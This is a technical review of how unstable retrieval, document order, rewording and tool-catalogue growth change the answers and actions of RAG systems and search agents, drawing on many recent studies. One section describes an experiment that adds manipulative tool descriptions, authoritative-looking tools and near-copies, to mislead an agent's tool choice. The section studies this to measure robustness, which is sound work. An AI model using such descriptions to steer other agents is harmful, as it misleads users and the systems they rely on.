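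| Jaccard similarity of passages | Share of questions | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% | 25.5 points |
| 0.2–0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% | 14.4 points |
| 0.5–1 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 4.3 points |

This is strong evidence that unstable retrieval itself changes answers. When the passages were the same, the model was almost equally consistent in all three groups, and the gap shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. It would not have shrunk this much if questions with unstable retrieval were simply harder to answer consistently.

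Average accuracy barely changed, as with the corpus expansion. On the four datasets with short answers, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference differed by at most 2.1 percentage points between the original questions and their paraphrases. On TriviaQA, it was 56.0% for the originals and 55.0% for the paraphrases, although more than a fifth of the answer pairs disagreed.

On long answers, disagreement does not always mean an error, because the judge was told to count two answers as inconsistent if they presented different facts, even if both were correct.

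Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. In an early trial, the model writing the paraphrases turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. When the model wrote paraphrases without seeing the correct answer, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 37% to 27%. Hamman and colleagues therefore gave it the answer for the four short-answer datasets, but not for ELI5 or Natural Questions. Altered questions probably don't explain the gap in the table above, because when the passages were identical, answers in the low-similarity group disagreed hardly more than other answers.

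### How retrieval adds its own prompt sensitivity

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different versions of a prompt give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. It occurs even without retrieval. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat multiple-choice medical questions with the options in 20 different orders. Its accuracy stayed close to 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but its answer changed in at least one order for about 60% of the questions.

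That 60% includes even questions where only one of the 20 answers differed. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same answer. They classed questions with a self-consistency below 0.8 as random and the rest as consistently right or consistently wrong.

To study retrieval, the researchers paraphrased items from two datasets based on Wikipedia and used BM25 to find a supporting document for each wording. With these documents, many more questions got consistently correct answers. But many questions whose answers had been consistently wrong now got random ones, and a smaller number went from random to consistently wrong. Two examples with Llama 3 8B Instruct show how this can happen.

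One question asked when a bar owner named Tarracino retired. Without retrieval, the model usually answered 1992, which is wrong, and its self-consistency was 0.82, which is what ten matching answers out of eleven would give. With retrieval, some paraphrases of the question returned a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that answer. When a paraphrase missed the document, the model still answered 1992. Self-consistency fell to 0.45, about what a split of six to five would give.

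In the other example, the model usually answered correctly without retrieval, again with a self-consistency of 0.82. The item gave little context, so its paraphrases retrieved widely varying documents, some unrelated. The model then sometimes chose a wrong answer, and self-consistency fell to 0.49. Self-consistency fell by a similar amount in the first example, but there retrieval corrected some of the answers.

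Ganesh and colleagues attribute the added randomness to the retriever's sensitivity to wording. As evidence, they counted the questions where the retriever returned a different document for at least one paraphrase.

| Questions answered with retrieval | Wiki-FACTOR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 27% | 88% |
| Consistently wrong | 45% | 90% |
| Random | 73% | 93% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On Wiki-FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, the differences are large, and all 16 models showed a similar pattern. FEVER, a test of judging whether claims are true, gives much weaker support. The retrieved documents varied for nearly all its questions, whether or not the answer varied, and for two of the models the random group had the lowest figure.

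Unlike Hamman and colleagues, they did not repeat the test with the documents held fixed. They also did not check whether the paraphrases preserved the questions' meaning, so a bad paraphrase could have changed both the document and the answer. The two studies still agree in direction, and the one with the better control found a clear effect.

### When only the order changes

A list can keep all its documents and still lead to a different answer. Set overlap and Jaccard similarity would not register the change.

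The order of documents affects a language model's answer partly because of how the model processes position. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing biases in most models. The first tokens in the context receive too much attention, while the way models encode distance favours the most recent ones. The paper's own experiments show that the order of the other documents affects the answer even when the most useful one stays in place.

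Researchers gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five passages for each of 1,000 Natural Questions items. One passage, called the gold document, contained the answer. They kept it in a fixed position, rearranged the other four, and measured how often rearranging produced a wrong answer. They set the temperature to 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness.

| Position of the gold document | Rate of wrong answers from reordering |
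|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 71.4% |
| 3 | 81.9% |
| 4 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 84.4% |

These rates probably count a question if any of the tested orders leads to a wrong answer. If most orders did, shuffling the documents would sharply reduce accuracy, and it doesn't. The rates for RetRobust, a method that trains models to cope with irrelevant passages, ranged from 36% to 89%, but its accuracy on Natural Questions fell by only 3.8 points when Zhang and colleagues shuffled passages from a different retriever. Across the seven methods and three datasets they tested this way, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.7 points. So although most questions have some order that leads to a wrong answer, a random order usually lowers average accuracy only slightly.

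They also examined the model's internal state just before it began to answer, for all 120 possible orders of the five passages. In the early layers, the states for orders that led to different answers were mixed together. In the later layers, they separated into groups that largely matched the final answers, so the same evidence had already led to distinct states before the model wrote its first word.

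Order has a more direct effect when two documents contradict each other. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions from one correct document and one incorrect one. Swapping the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model, and averaged 18.6%. Every model was more accurate with the correct document first, by between 2.1 percentage points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 19.3 (Phi-4), so choosing a different model can remove much of the problem.

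Newer models can still be sensitive to the position of a document. *BERAG* (2026) reports a test on questions about images, in which the researchers moved the gold document to different positions in a list of twenty. Qwen3-VL outperformed the older Qwen2-VL overall, but it still did much better when the gold document was among the first four.

Tests that move a single gold document may poorly represent ordinary use. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) points out that a real top-k may contain several relevant passages or none, along with passages that mislead the model. Moving one passage up moves another down, so a change that puts a useful passage in a favoured position may do the same for a misleading one.

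The homeware shop is most at risk when a search returns both the old refund page, with its 30-day limit, and the new one, with a 14-day limit. If their scores were almost tied, a small rewording of the query could swap their order. A customer who reported damage on day 20 might then get a refund with one wording and a refusal with the other, although both searches returned the same pages.

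## How small differences grow over a multi-step search

An agent reads the results of one search before it writes the next query, so a small difference in the first query can affect every later step. The difference can also disappear when a later search finds what the first one missed.

Suppose the homeware shop's agent handles the same message about a broken sale lamp twice. In one run, random sampling produces the first query "damaged lamp refund", and the results include the page on delivery damage. That page requires a photograph, so the agent searches for how customers can send one and then approves the refund. In the other run, the first query is "sale lamp refund", and the page on returning sale items comes first. The agent searches for exceptions to the rule on sale items, finds none, and refuses the refund. The one-word difference changed which documents the agent retrieved, and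 these affected its next query and when it stopped. If the search for exceptions had returned the delivery damage page, both runs would have ended in a refund.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe a real case in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A coding agent had to add a method to Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens were the same in two runs. Then the agent wrote in one run that it would search for the Paginator class, and in the other that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

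### A model of divergence and recovery

Compare two runs of the same task after each step. The runs are together if they have found evidence that leads to the same decision, and apart if they haven't. Let d be the chance that a pair of runs that is together comes apart at the next step, and r the chance that a pair that is apart comes back together. If p is the share of pairs that are apart now, the share after the next step is

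p′ = p · (1 − r) + (1 − p) · d

The share stops changing when as many pairs rejoin as come apart, which happens at

p* = d / (d + r)

Starting from a share p₀, the share after n steps is

pₙ = p* + (p₀ − p*) · (1 − d − r)ⁿ

If d + r is between 0 and 1, the share apart rises when it is below p* and falls when it is above. The table uses a 5% chance of divergence per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | All pairs start together: apart after 5 steps | After 20 steps | Half start apart: apart after 5 steps | After 20 steps | Long run |
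|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 64% | 61% | 82% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 14% | 17% | 22% | 17% | 17% |

*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a Google position paper with no measurements of its own, states that an agent's reliability decays exponentially as its trajectory gets longer. In this model, that is true only if recovery is impossible. With any recovery, the share of pairs that are apart levels off.

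However, the agent can recover only until it answers the customer or pays the refund. After that, r is zero for that task, and any remaining difference is permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds permanent failure to a similar model of a single run. In its illustrative example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never corrected, and about 60% survive if each step has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error.

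In practice, d and r also change during a run. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated runs in which, after one tool call departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. A run that has strayed may therefore be harder to bring back than the model assumes.

The retriever affects both chances. On a fixed snapshot with repeatable search, two runs receive different documents only if they send different queries, so

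d = w · s

where w is the chance that the queries differ and s is the chance that such a difference changes the decisive evidence. If the queries differ at half of all steps and one in ten of those differences matters, d is 5%. Randomness in the model largely determines w, while the retriever's sensitivity to wording largely determines s. On the live web, identical queries can return different lists as well, which adds to d. But sensitivity to wording can also help recovery, because an agent that rewords a failed query needs the new wording to return something different.

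### Ten runs of a deployed system

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) at Adobe studied a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question came with one documentation page known to answer it, and a run succeeded if it retrieved that page.

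| Measure | Success |
|---|---|
| Any-run: at least one of the ten runs found the page | 69.4% |
| Per-run: average over all 7,390 runs | 61.5% |
| Every-run: all ten runs found the page | 50.9% |

For most questions, the agent had the same result in all ten runs. It always found the page for 50.9% of the questions and never found it for 30.6%. The gap between the top and bottom figures comes from the remaining 18.5%, or about 137 questions, for which it found the page in some runs but not others. General unreliability would have produced a much wider gap. If every question had an equal and independent 61.5% chance in each run, all ten runs would succeed for only 0.615¹⁰, or 0.8%, of the questions, and at least one run would succeed for practically all of them.

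The average success rate for those 137 questions was (61.5 − 50.9) / 18.5, or 57%, though some may have failed only once in ten runs and others nine times. With more runs, some of the questions that succeeded all ten times would probably fail occasionally too.

Gupta and colleagues then had a language model compare the answers. Ten runs make 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 in total, and the answers differed in 8,092 of them, about 24%. One run finding the page and the other missing it can explain fewer than half of these differences. A question can have at most 25 such pairs, so the 137 unstable questions have at most 3,425. So in at least 4,667 of the pairs with different answers, both runs found the page or both missed it.

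### Where the runs came apart

For each pair with different answers, Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

| First difference | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| *of which: number of searches in the first round* | *20.1%* |
| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
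| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For example, when asked about administrative and usage reporting, the agent sent four searches at once in one run, including some about audit logs. In another run it sent three, which focused on administrative reporting and types of report.

The study labels its largest category "retrieval", but the differences were in how the agent decided to search a fixed collection. It compared the queries the agent sent, not the results they returned. If one run sends three queries and another sends four, the two runs should receive different documents even from a perfectly stable retriever, so the study doesn't show that any ranking was unstable. About 10% of the pairs differed only in small wording changes that accumulated. An unstable ranking might have made some of those changes matter, but testing that would require comparing the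 results.

The first difference between two runs also may not be why their answers differ. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs whose answers matched, so their breakdown doesn't show how often those runs also began with different numbers of searches. If they did so just as often, the 20.1% would be weak evidence about causes. The detection rule is also more sensitive to the number of searches than to their wording. Any difference in number counts, but two equally large sets of queries count as different only if their least similar pair has a word similarity below 0.40.

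### Rewording a question that needs several searches

The Adobe agent received the same question each time, whereas *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested reworded questions. Its benchmark covers adaptive RAG, in which the system decides as it goes along whether to search and what to search for. Software produced six versions of each question, including an informal one, a command and a misspelled one. Twelve people also rewrote 600 questions from six datasets, producing two versions of each.

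Human rewrites changed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Each case had two rewrites and was counted if either one changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewrite could be as low as half that.

Accuracy also fell on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. QwQ-32B answered 63.4% of the original questions correctly but only 50.6% of the misspelled ones. Those runs used BM25, which is known to handle misspellings poorly, but accuracy also fell with embedding search, from 59.2% to 45.8% with misspellings and to 43.4% with human rewrites. The misspellings were severe (one question had "ght childer ar the directer" for "the child of the director"), so ordinary typing errors would probably reduce accuracy less. Both models in the study are also well behind current ones.

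Rewording also changed when the agent stopped. When QwQ-32B wrote its own searches on the same dataset, the number of searches it ran for a reworded question differed from the number for the original by about 80% on average.

In one example of how the searches drift, the question is whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born earlier. The similarity column compares the embeddings of the two queries.

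| Search | From the original question | From a human rewrite | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director of *Priscilla* | Director of *Priscilla* | 0.99 |
| 2 | Director of *Harvest* | Director of *Harvest* | 1.00 |
| 3 | Birth year of the director of *Harvest* | Director of the film *Harvest* | 0.85 |
| 4 | Birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo | Director of the Korean film *Harvest* | 0.13 |

From the third search on, the rewritten question's queries no longer retrieved any supporting documents. *Harvest* is an Ethiopian film, so the fourth query targeted the wrong country. The original run also went wrong, since Carnimeo was an Italian director who made neither film, yet the benchmark records its fourth search as a success. Across the dataset, searches based on human rewrites found supporting documents less and less often in later rounds, and the decline was steeper than for the original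 questions.

Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain from drifting queries to wrong answers, but the links weaken along the way. Query drift correlated with drift in the retrieved documents at 0.75 and with missing evidence at 0.35, while missing evidence correlated with loss of accuracy at only 0.20. This pattern is consistent with many differences disappearing before they reach the answer, but it would also appear if the model could answer correctly without the missing evidence. Some of the drift may be ordinary variation between runs.

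### Changing one word of an agent's query

In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes, this time to the agent's own queries. They replaced one word with a synonym, added a word or deleted one, then compared the embeddings of the results from the original and altered queries. Many pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.6. Only part of this counts as retrieval instability, and the synonym swaps are the fairest test of it, because adding or deleting a word can change what a query asks for.

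Such changes seem to matter more for some models than for others. When Fu and colleagues ran agents twice on 3,197 questions, GPT-4o got 8.3% of the questions right in only one of the two runs. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did so on about 17%. The Qwen2.5 agents got about as many questions right in only one run as in both.

They also altered the query in the first round only and counted how many correct answers became wrong. This comes closest to a direct test of recovery, because the agent could still search again with unaltered queries. GPT-4o lost fewer correct answers than Search-R1, a small model trained to search. The researchers' own agent, trained to check its results against a stated goal, also lost fewer than Search-R1.

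The stronger model may have recovered by searching better, or it may have known more of the answers. Some correct answers would also have become wrong without any alteration. If GPT-4o answers 8.3% of questions correctly in only one of two runs, about half of those, or 4% of all questions, should be right in the first run and wrong in the second.

### How much of this is the model's own randomness?

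Runs can diverge even if the search tool is stable. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks and found that runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their tokens. These agents search for code with commands that match text exactly, as in the Paginator example. Such commands don't rank results, so the same command on the same files gives the same result.

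With the temperature set to zero, runs still diverged, but later. For one model, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5th to 56th. Success rates still varied between runs by about as much as before, which the researchers attribute to numerical effects such as batching. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also reports that variation between runs persists at temperature zero.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested search agents built on four models. The agents answered 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, using keyword search over a small fixed set of paragraphs. The runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks with Llama 3.1 70B, but in only 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The chance of divergence therefore depends heavily on the model, even with the same search tool and documents.

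Agents that vary little between runs can still be wrong. Mehta found that 61% of Claude's errors, compared with 25% of Llama's, were on tasks where the model's ten runs followed at most two different paths. A majority vote among three runs raised no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit the agent to a wrong path and tend to recur across runs.

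Two runs can also search in the same way and still reach different conclusions. Among the Adobe pairs that differed only in the final answer, Gupta and colleagues found 185 with contradictory facts. In one case, the agent was asked what a development sandbox (a testing environment) is. It answered in one run that production sandboxes, which are for live use, cannot be reset, and in another that they can be, with caution. In a similar case from *Taxi* (2026), which compares models on possible security flaws in software, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order but disagreed about whether the flaw was real.

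Sampling and numerical effects are enough to explain the Adobe results, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to sampling. These effects may also account for some of the drift in the rewording experiments. They explain why two queries differ, but whether a one-word difference brings back different evidence depends on the retriever, which is why w and s are separate in the model.

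Once a search returns a different list of results, it is hard to tell whether later differences come from retrieval or from randomness in the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if the retrieved material changes, the next call to the model is no longer a repeat under the same conditions. Even a model with no randomness could then write a different query.

### Do agents recover by searching again?

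In the Adobe system, 68% of the runs that found the right page did so in the first round of searching and another 24% in the second, so about a third of the successes came from searching again. In 90% of the runs that found the page, the agent kept searching afterwards, apparently without recognising that it had succeeded.

Harder questions give agents more opportunity to recover from early searches that miss the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents the same 830 questions, the same retriever and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the agent, 29% to 52% of runs had found a document containing the answer after five searches, and 60% to 86% had by the end. On the 366 questions where only some agents found such a document, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time,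 compared with 2.2% for the others.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover late what they miss early, but their data support this only if "early" covers a large part of the run. Agents recovered substantially between the 5th and 25th searches, but little after that. After 25 searches, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share, but the median run had only 14 to 33 searches. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, so a long search more often indicated trouble than recovery.

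Stronger agents also wasted fewer searches. The weakest of the six, gpt-oss-120b, sent a near-copy of its previous query 5% of the time, and the strongest, GLM 5.1, almost never did. *Harness-Search* (2026) similarly reports that several search agents drift back towards the words of their first query in later rounds. These agents will probably get much the same documents again.

Recovery also depends on not stopping too soon. The *Harness-Search* system includes an auditor that can reject an agent's attempt to finish. In 1,667 cases, the agent had to continue while key documents were still missing. Further searching found at least one of those documents in 347 of these cases (21%). *SearchAuditor* (2026) finds that evidence the agent never retrieved accounted for 16% to 19% of failures among agents that made the most tool calls, and 29% to 33% among those that made the fewest. The agents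 that made the most calls more often failed by mishandling evidence they had found.

The agent's next step also matters. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), language models requested clinical evidence one piece at a time. The next request found something new 43% of the time after a request that only repeated known evidence, and 34% of the time after a request that matched nothing. After a repeat, requests that switched to another category of evidence succeeded more often than those that didn't (50% against 17%). After a failed match, they succeeded less often (28% against 65%). Finding something new is easier than finding the particular document that another run found, so these rates are probably higher than the r in the model.

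These results don't establish how well the strongest agents of late 2026 recover. Liu and colleagues tested six open-weight models and none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also compared different agents rather than repeated runs of the same agent. Fu and colleagues did alter the first query and track what happened, but they used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

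Agents correct many errors whose effects they can see. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents operating websites and desktop programs and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's page.

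Agents can fail to correct a mistaken belief even when the evidence against it is in their context. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

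When a search misses a document, the agent may see no contradiction in the results. If the shop's agent retrieves only the page on returning sale items, it sees a clear rule that appears to answer the customer's question and no sign that another search would find an exception.

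## When retrieval decides which tools, rules and products an agent acts on

People can often correct a wrong answer before it does any harm, but a tool call takes effect at once. Suppose a customer tells the homeware shop that a lamp arrived broken. The agent may need to find the rule on delivery damage, the tool that issues refunds and, if the customer prefers a replacement, a lamp to send. If the search misses the rule or the refund tool, the agent can't use it. If the agent pays the wrong person or deletes an order, another search may come too late to help. Lin and colleagues' test with missing records showed that a failed search doesn't reliably stop an agent.

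Substitutes are also scarcer than they are for general knowledge on the web. A shop is unlikely to have several tools that issue refunds.

### Tool descriptions as documents

Tool retrieval uses search to choose which tools an agent sees. The corpus is a catalogue of tools, and each document gives one tool's name, purpose and required parameters, such as an order number and an amount. The retriever compares these descriptions with the request and puts the top-k matches, called the shortlist, into the model's context. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of a description at roughly 200 tokens, so showing 100 tools takes up about 20,000 tokens before the model reads the request.

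Requests and tool descriptions often share few words, because a customer describes a problem and a tool description states a function. For example, "My lamp came broken" shares no words with "returns a payment to the original card". *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) argues that similarity of meaning isn't enough either, and its method lowers a tool's score if the request lacks parameters the tool needs.

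Many tasks need several tools, and one missing tool can block the whole task. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) therefore reports comprehensiveness, which is 1 if the top-k results contain every required tool and 0 otherwise. If a retriever had an independent 90% chance of finding each tool, it would find all five tools for a task only 59% of the time. The paper also argues that incomplete labels make retrievers look worse than they are, because a shortlist that lacks the expected tool may contain another that would also work.

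### The same task in different words

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested tool retrieval on a catalogue of 1,228 working tools in areas such as travel, finance and music. In one part of the benchmark, each request has two versions that require the same tools. The simple version states the requirement, such as hotels sorted by review score, while the hard version only implies it by asking for hotels with a good record. Three embedding models each retrieved 20 tools per request from the full catalogue.

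| Embedding model | Required tools found, simple version | Required tools found, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 84% | 48% |
| all-MiniLM | 87% | 46% |
| ToolBench-IR | 88% | 48% |

The gap gives a minimum for how much the shortlists changed. With all-MiniLM, at least 41% of the required tools were on the shortlist for the simple version but not on the one for the hard version.

To see how this affected the agent's choices, He and colleagues counted how often it selected exactly the expected set of tools. When Claude 4 received every tool from the relevant area, it selected the exact set for 85% of simple requests and 45% of hard ones, so indirect wording made selection harder even without retrieval. When it received only the 20 tools that bge-large retrieved from that area, it still selected the exact set for 85% of simple requests, but for only 3% of hard ones.

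Searching again recovered most of this loss. He and colleagues also ran Claude 4 in a loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. It chose the right set of tools for 3% of the hard requests when it searched only once at the start, and for 47% when it searched before every step, about the same as when it could see every tool from the relevant area. The size of the loss may differ for ordinary paraphrases, which leave less to inference than the hard requests, and for current models, which are well ahead of Claude 4.

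### When the catalogue grows

As with pages, if a catalogue grows by a quarter and the new tools resemble the old ones, about a fifth of the average shortlist will change.

A retriever trained on a particular catalogue can also become less accurate as new tools are added. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoSemB*, trained a retriever on ToolBench, a large collection of tools and matching requests, but held some of the tools back. On one of their two sets of requests, accuracy fell by 4.6% in relative terms when 10% of the tools were new to the retriever, 13.8% when 20% were new, and 21.7% when 30% were new. When given a request for colourful alcohol-free cocktails for children, the retriever returned a general recipe tool instead of the correct cocktail database, which was new to it.

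Retrieval can therefore fail in two opposite ways as a catalogue grows. New tools may push a needed one off the shortlist, or the retriever may keep returning familiar tools when a new one would serve the request better. Comparing shortlists from before and after the growth would not reveal the second problem, because the shortlist stays the same.

### How many tools to show

A longer shortlist is less likely to lose the right tool after a small change in ranking, but it also gives the model more wrong tools to choose from. Repantis and colleagues measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests, a catalogue of 370 tools and keyword search. They compared fixed-length shortlists with an adaptive one. A small trained program set the adaptive shortlist's length for each request, based on the retriever's scores. The model had to pick exactly one tool.

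| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it when it is there | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth. When the adaptive list included that tool, the model picked it 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% from the fixed list of five. But the adaptive list left the tool out for about 38% of these requests, so overall the model picked the right tool for only about 48% of them, compared with 61% with the fixed list.

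A second test, on 600 requests from ToolBench, shows a similar trade-off. The adaptive list included 16.7% of the right tools that ranked sixth to twentieth, all of which a list of five would miss. This gained about 13 requests, but the adaptive list lost about 30 others by stopping before it reached the right tool in second to fifth place.

These tests did not include rewordings, but they indicate the possible effect of a rewording that moves a tool across the cut-off. An adaptive list has a cut-off too, and its position depends on scores that also change with wording. The tests also did not check whether the model would have correctly used the tool it chose.

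### Letting a repeated search return something new

*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) presents BRIA, a method that searches a catalogue of 1,897 tools and returns 50 at a time. If the agent repeats a query, BRIA is designed to skip the tools it has already returned and provide the next best ones. This change in results does not count as retrieval instability, because an agent that repeats its query after an inadequate shortlist needs different tools.

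The researchers tested the feature with GPT-6 Luna on 75 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On PlanBench-XL, whose retail tasks need at least five tool calls, success rose from 16.0% to 22.7%. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real software services, the average score for correct claims in the answer rose from 60.5% to 62.4%. The PlanBench-XL gain is only five tasks, so its true size is uncertain.

The wider results show more clearly how much an agent's success depends on the shortlist. One PlanBench-XL task gives a shipment number and asks when the refund was completed. The agent has to find the order, the return request, the internal review and then the refund before it can look up the time. The descriptions of the later tools have little in common with the original request. None of the three models Mazhar and colleagues tested solved a single sampled PlanBench-XL task when given, at the start,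 only the 50 tools that best matched the request. On the full benchmark, no method solved more than 12% of the tasks in which the agent never saw all the tools needed for any one solution.

BRIA also tries competing tools in separate branches and keeps only the useful results. It restricts these branches to tools that read data, and the MCP-Atlas test used only such tools. BRIA improved answers on MCP-Atlas, but the tests do not show whether it would make payments or deletions safer.

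### Accidental and deliberate additions

Some catalogues accept tools from outside publishers, who may write descriptions to attract agents. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) measured how adding such tools changes an agent's choice. Their main measure is the satisfaction probability, the chance that the agent picks a tool that fulfils the request.

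Each trial began with 300 tools and a shortlist of ten. A language model then wrote descriptions for five competing tools and replaced them in each of ten rounds, based on which tool the agent had just picked. A trial counted as a success only if the agent picked a suitable tool in every round.

From S successes in n trials, Yeon and colleagues calculated an upper bound p on the satisfaction probability, using the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the value of p that solves

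Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, for j = 0 to S

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. If the true probability were p, a result as poor as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. About 180 successes in 1,000 trials give a bound of roughly 0.20. A low bound certifies that the agent is unreliable under the tested additions, but a high bound does not certify that it is reliable.

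The table gives the bounds for Llama 3.1 8B under the two most damaging kinds of addition. In the last column, the added tools also changed over ten rounds, but the changes were not based on feedback from the agent's choices.

| Added tools | No additions | 1 round | 10 rounds | 10 rounds, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that appear more authoritative | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Near-copies of existing tools | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

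The paper's headline comparison is between the bounds of about 0.20 and success rates of at least 0.69 to 0.75 on the original catalogue. This exaggerates the effect, because the higher figures are for a single choice while the lower ones require ten correct choices in a row. The one-round results are a fairer comparison and still show a large drop.

Both the retriever and the model contributed to the failures. The near-copies pushed the right tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials after one round and in 89% after ten. But in the test with authoritative-looking tools, forcing the right tool onto the shortlist raised the bound only from 0.20 to 0.43, so the model often chose badly even when the right tool was on the shortlist. The four models in the main tests have 4 to 14 billion parameters, and today's leading models may be harder to mislead.

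The displacement formula helps distinguish deliberate additions from ordinary growth. If five new tools were no more relevant to the request than the existing 300, a tool on the shortlist would have an average chance of 5/305, or 1.6%, of losing its place. Over ten rounds, its chance of losing its place at least once would be no more than about 16%. A rate of 89% therefore requires new tools that compete for the same requests.

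Such competition can still be accidental. Several companies might publish tools for the same service, or the shop might leave three old versions of its refund tool in the catalogue. Yeon and colleagues found that added tools had more than a small effect even without feedback from the agent's choices, contrary to what they expected. This was especially clear for near-copies, where removing the feedback raised the bound only from 0.20 to 0.24. Crowding by similar tools can therefore cause most of the harm even if nobody adapts them to the agent. Real duplicates would probably do less harm because some would work, whereas the tools added in this experiment had no function behind their descriptions.

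An engineer can't tell from a changed shortlist alone whether someone intended the change. They would learn more by checking who published the new tools and whether the tools' descriptions keep changing in response to the agent's choices.

### Finding the rule before acting

The tool-retrieval studies above mostly measure which tools an agent picks or what it answers. *τ-Knowledge*, the customer support benchmark, comes closer to measuring consequences because it checks whether the agent left a simulated bank's database in the correct state.

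Fourteen tools are always available in the benchmark, but another 51 appear only in the bank's documents, so the agent has to find their documentation before using them. The documents also contain rules that change what the agent should do. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Without access to the documents, agents completed only about 2% of the tasks.

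Even with access, reliability was low. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best setup at its release in March 2026 succeeded on the first attempt on 25.5% of tasks, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 9.3%. Sierra adds that the state of the art has since changed.

Unstable retrieval may not be the cause of that gap. Shi and colleagues also tested models with the documents supplied directly, and the best model's success rate still fell from about 40% to 26.8% when it had to succeed in all four attempts. The model's actions varied even though it had nothing to retrieve. The simulated customer, played by another language model, could also word its messages differently each time.

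The search method had little effect on average success, which was 16.9% and 17.1% with two embedding models and 17.0% with BM25. Agents could search without limit, and they searched more when the retriever was weaker. Shi and colleagues expect the method to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequence of actions as well as the outcome. In one test, coding agents had to look up their task on an issue-tracking server instead of reading it in the prompt. The accuracy of an agent running Kimi K2 fell to 25%. On scales where 1 means identical behaviour, the agent scored 0.93 for using tools in the same proportions but 0.55 for using them in the same order.

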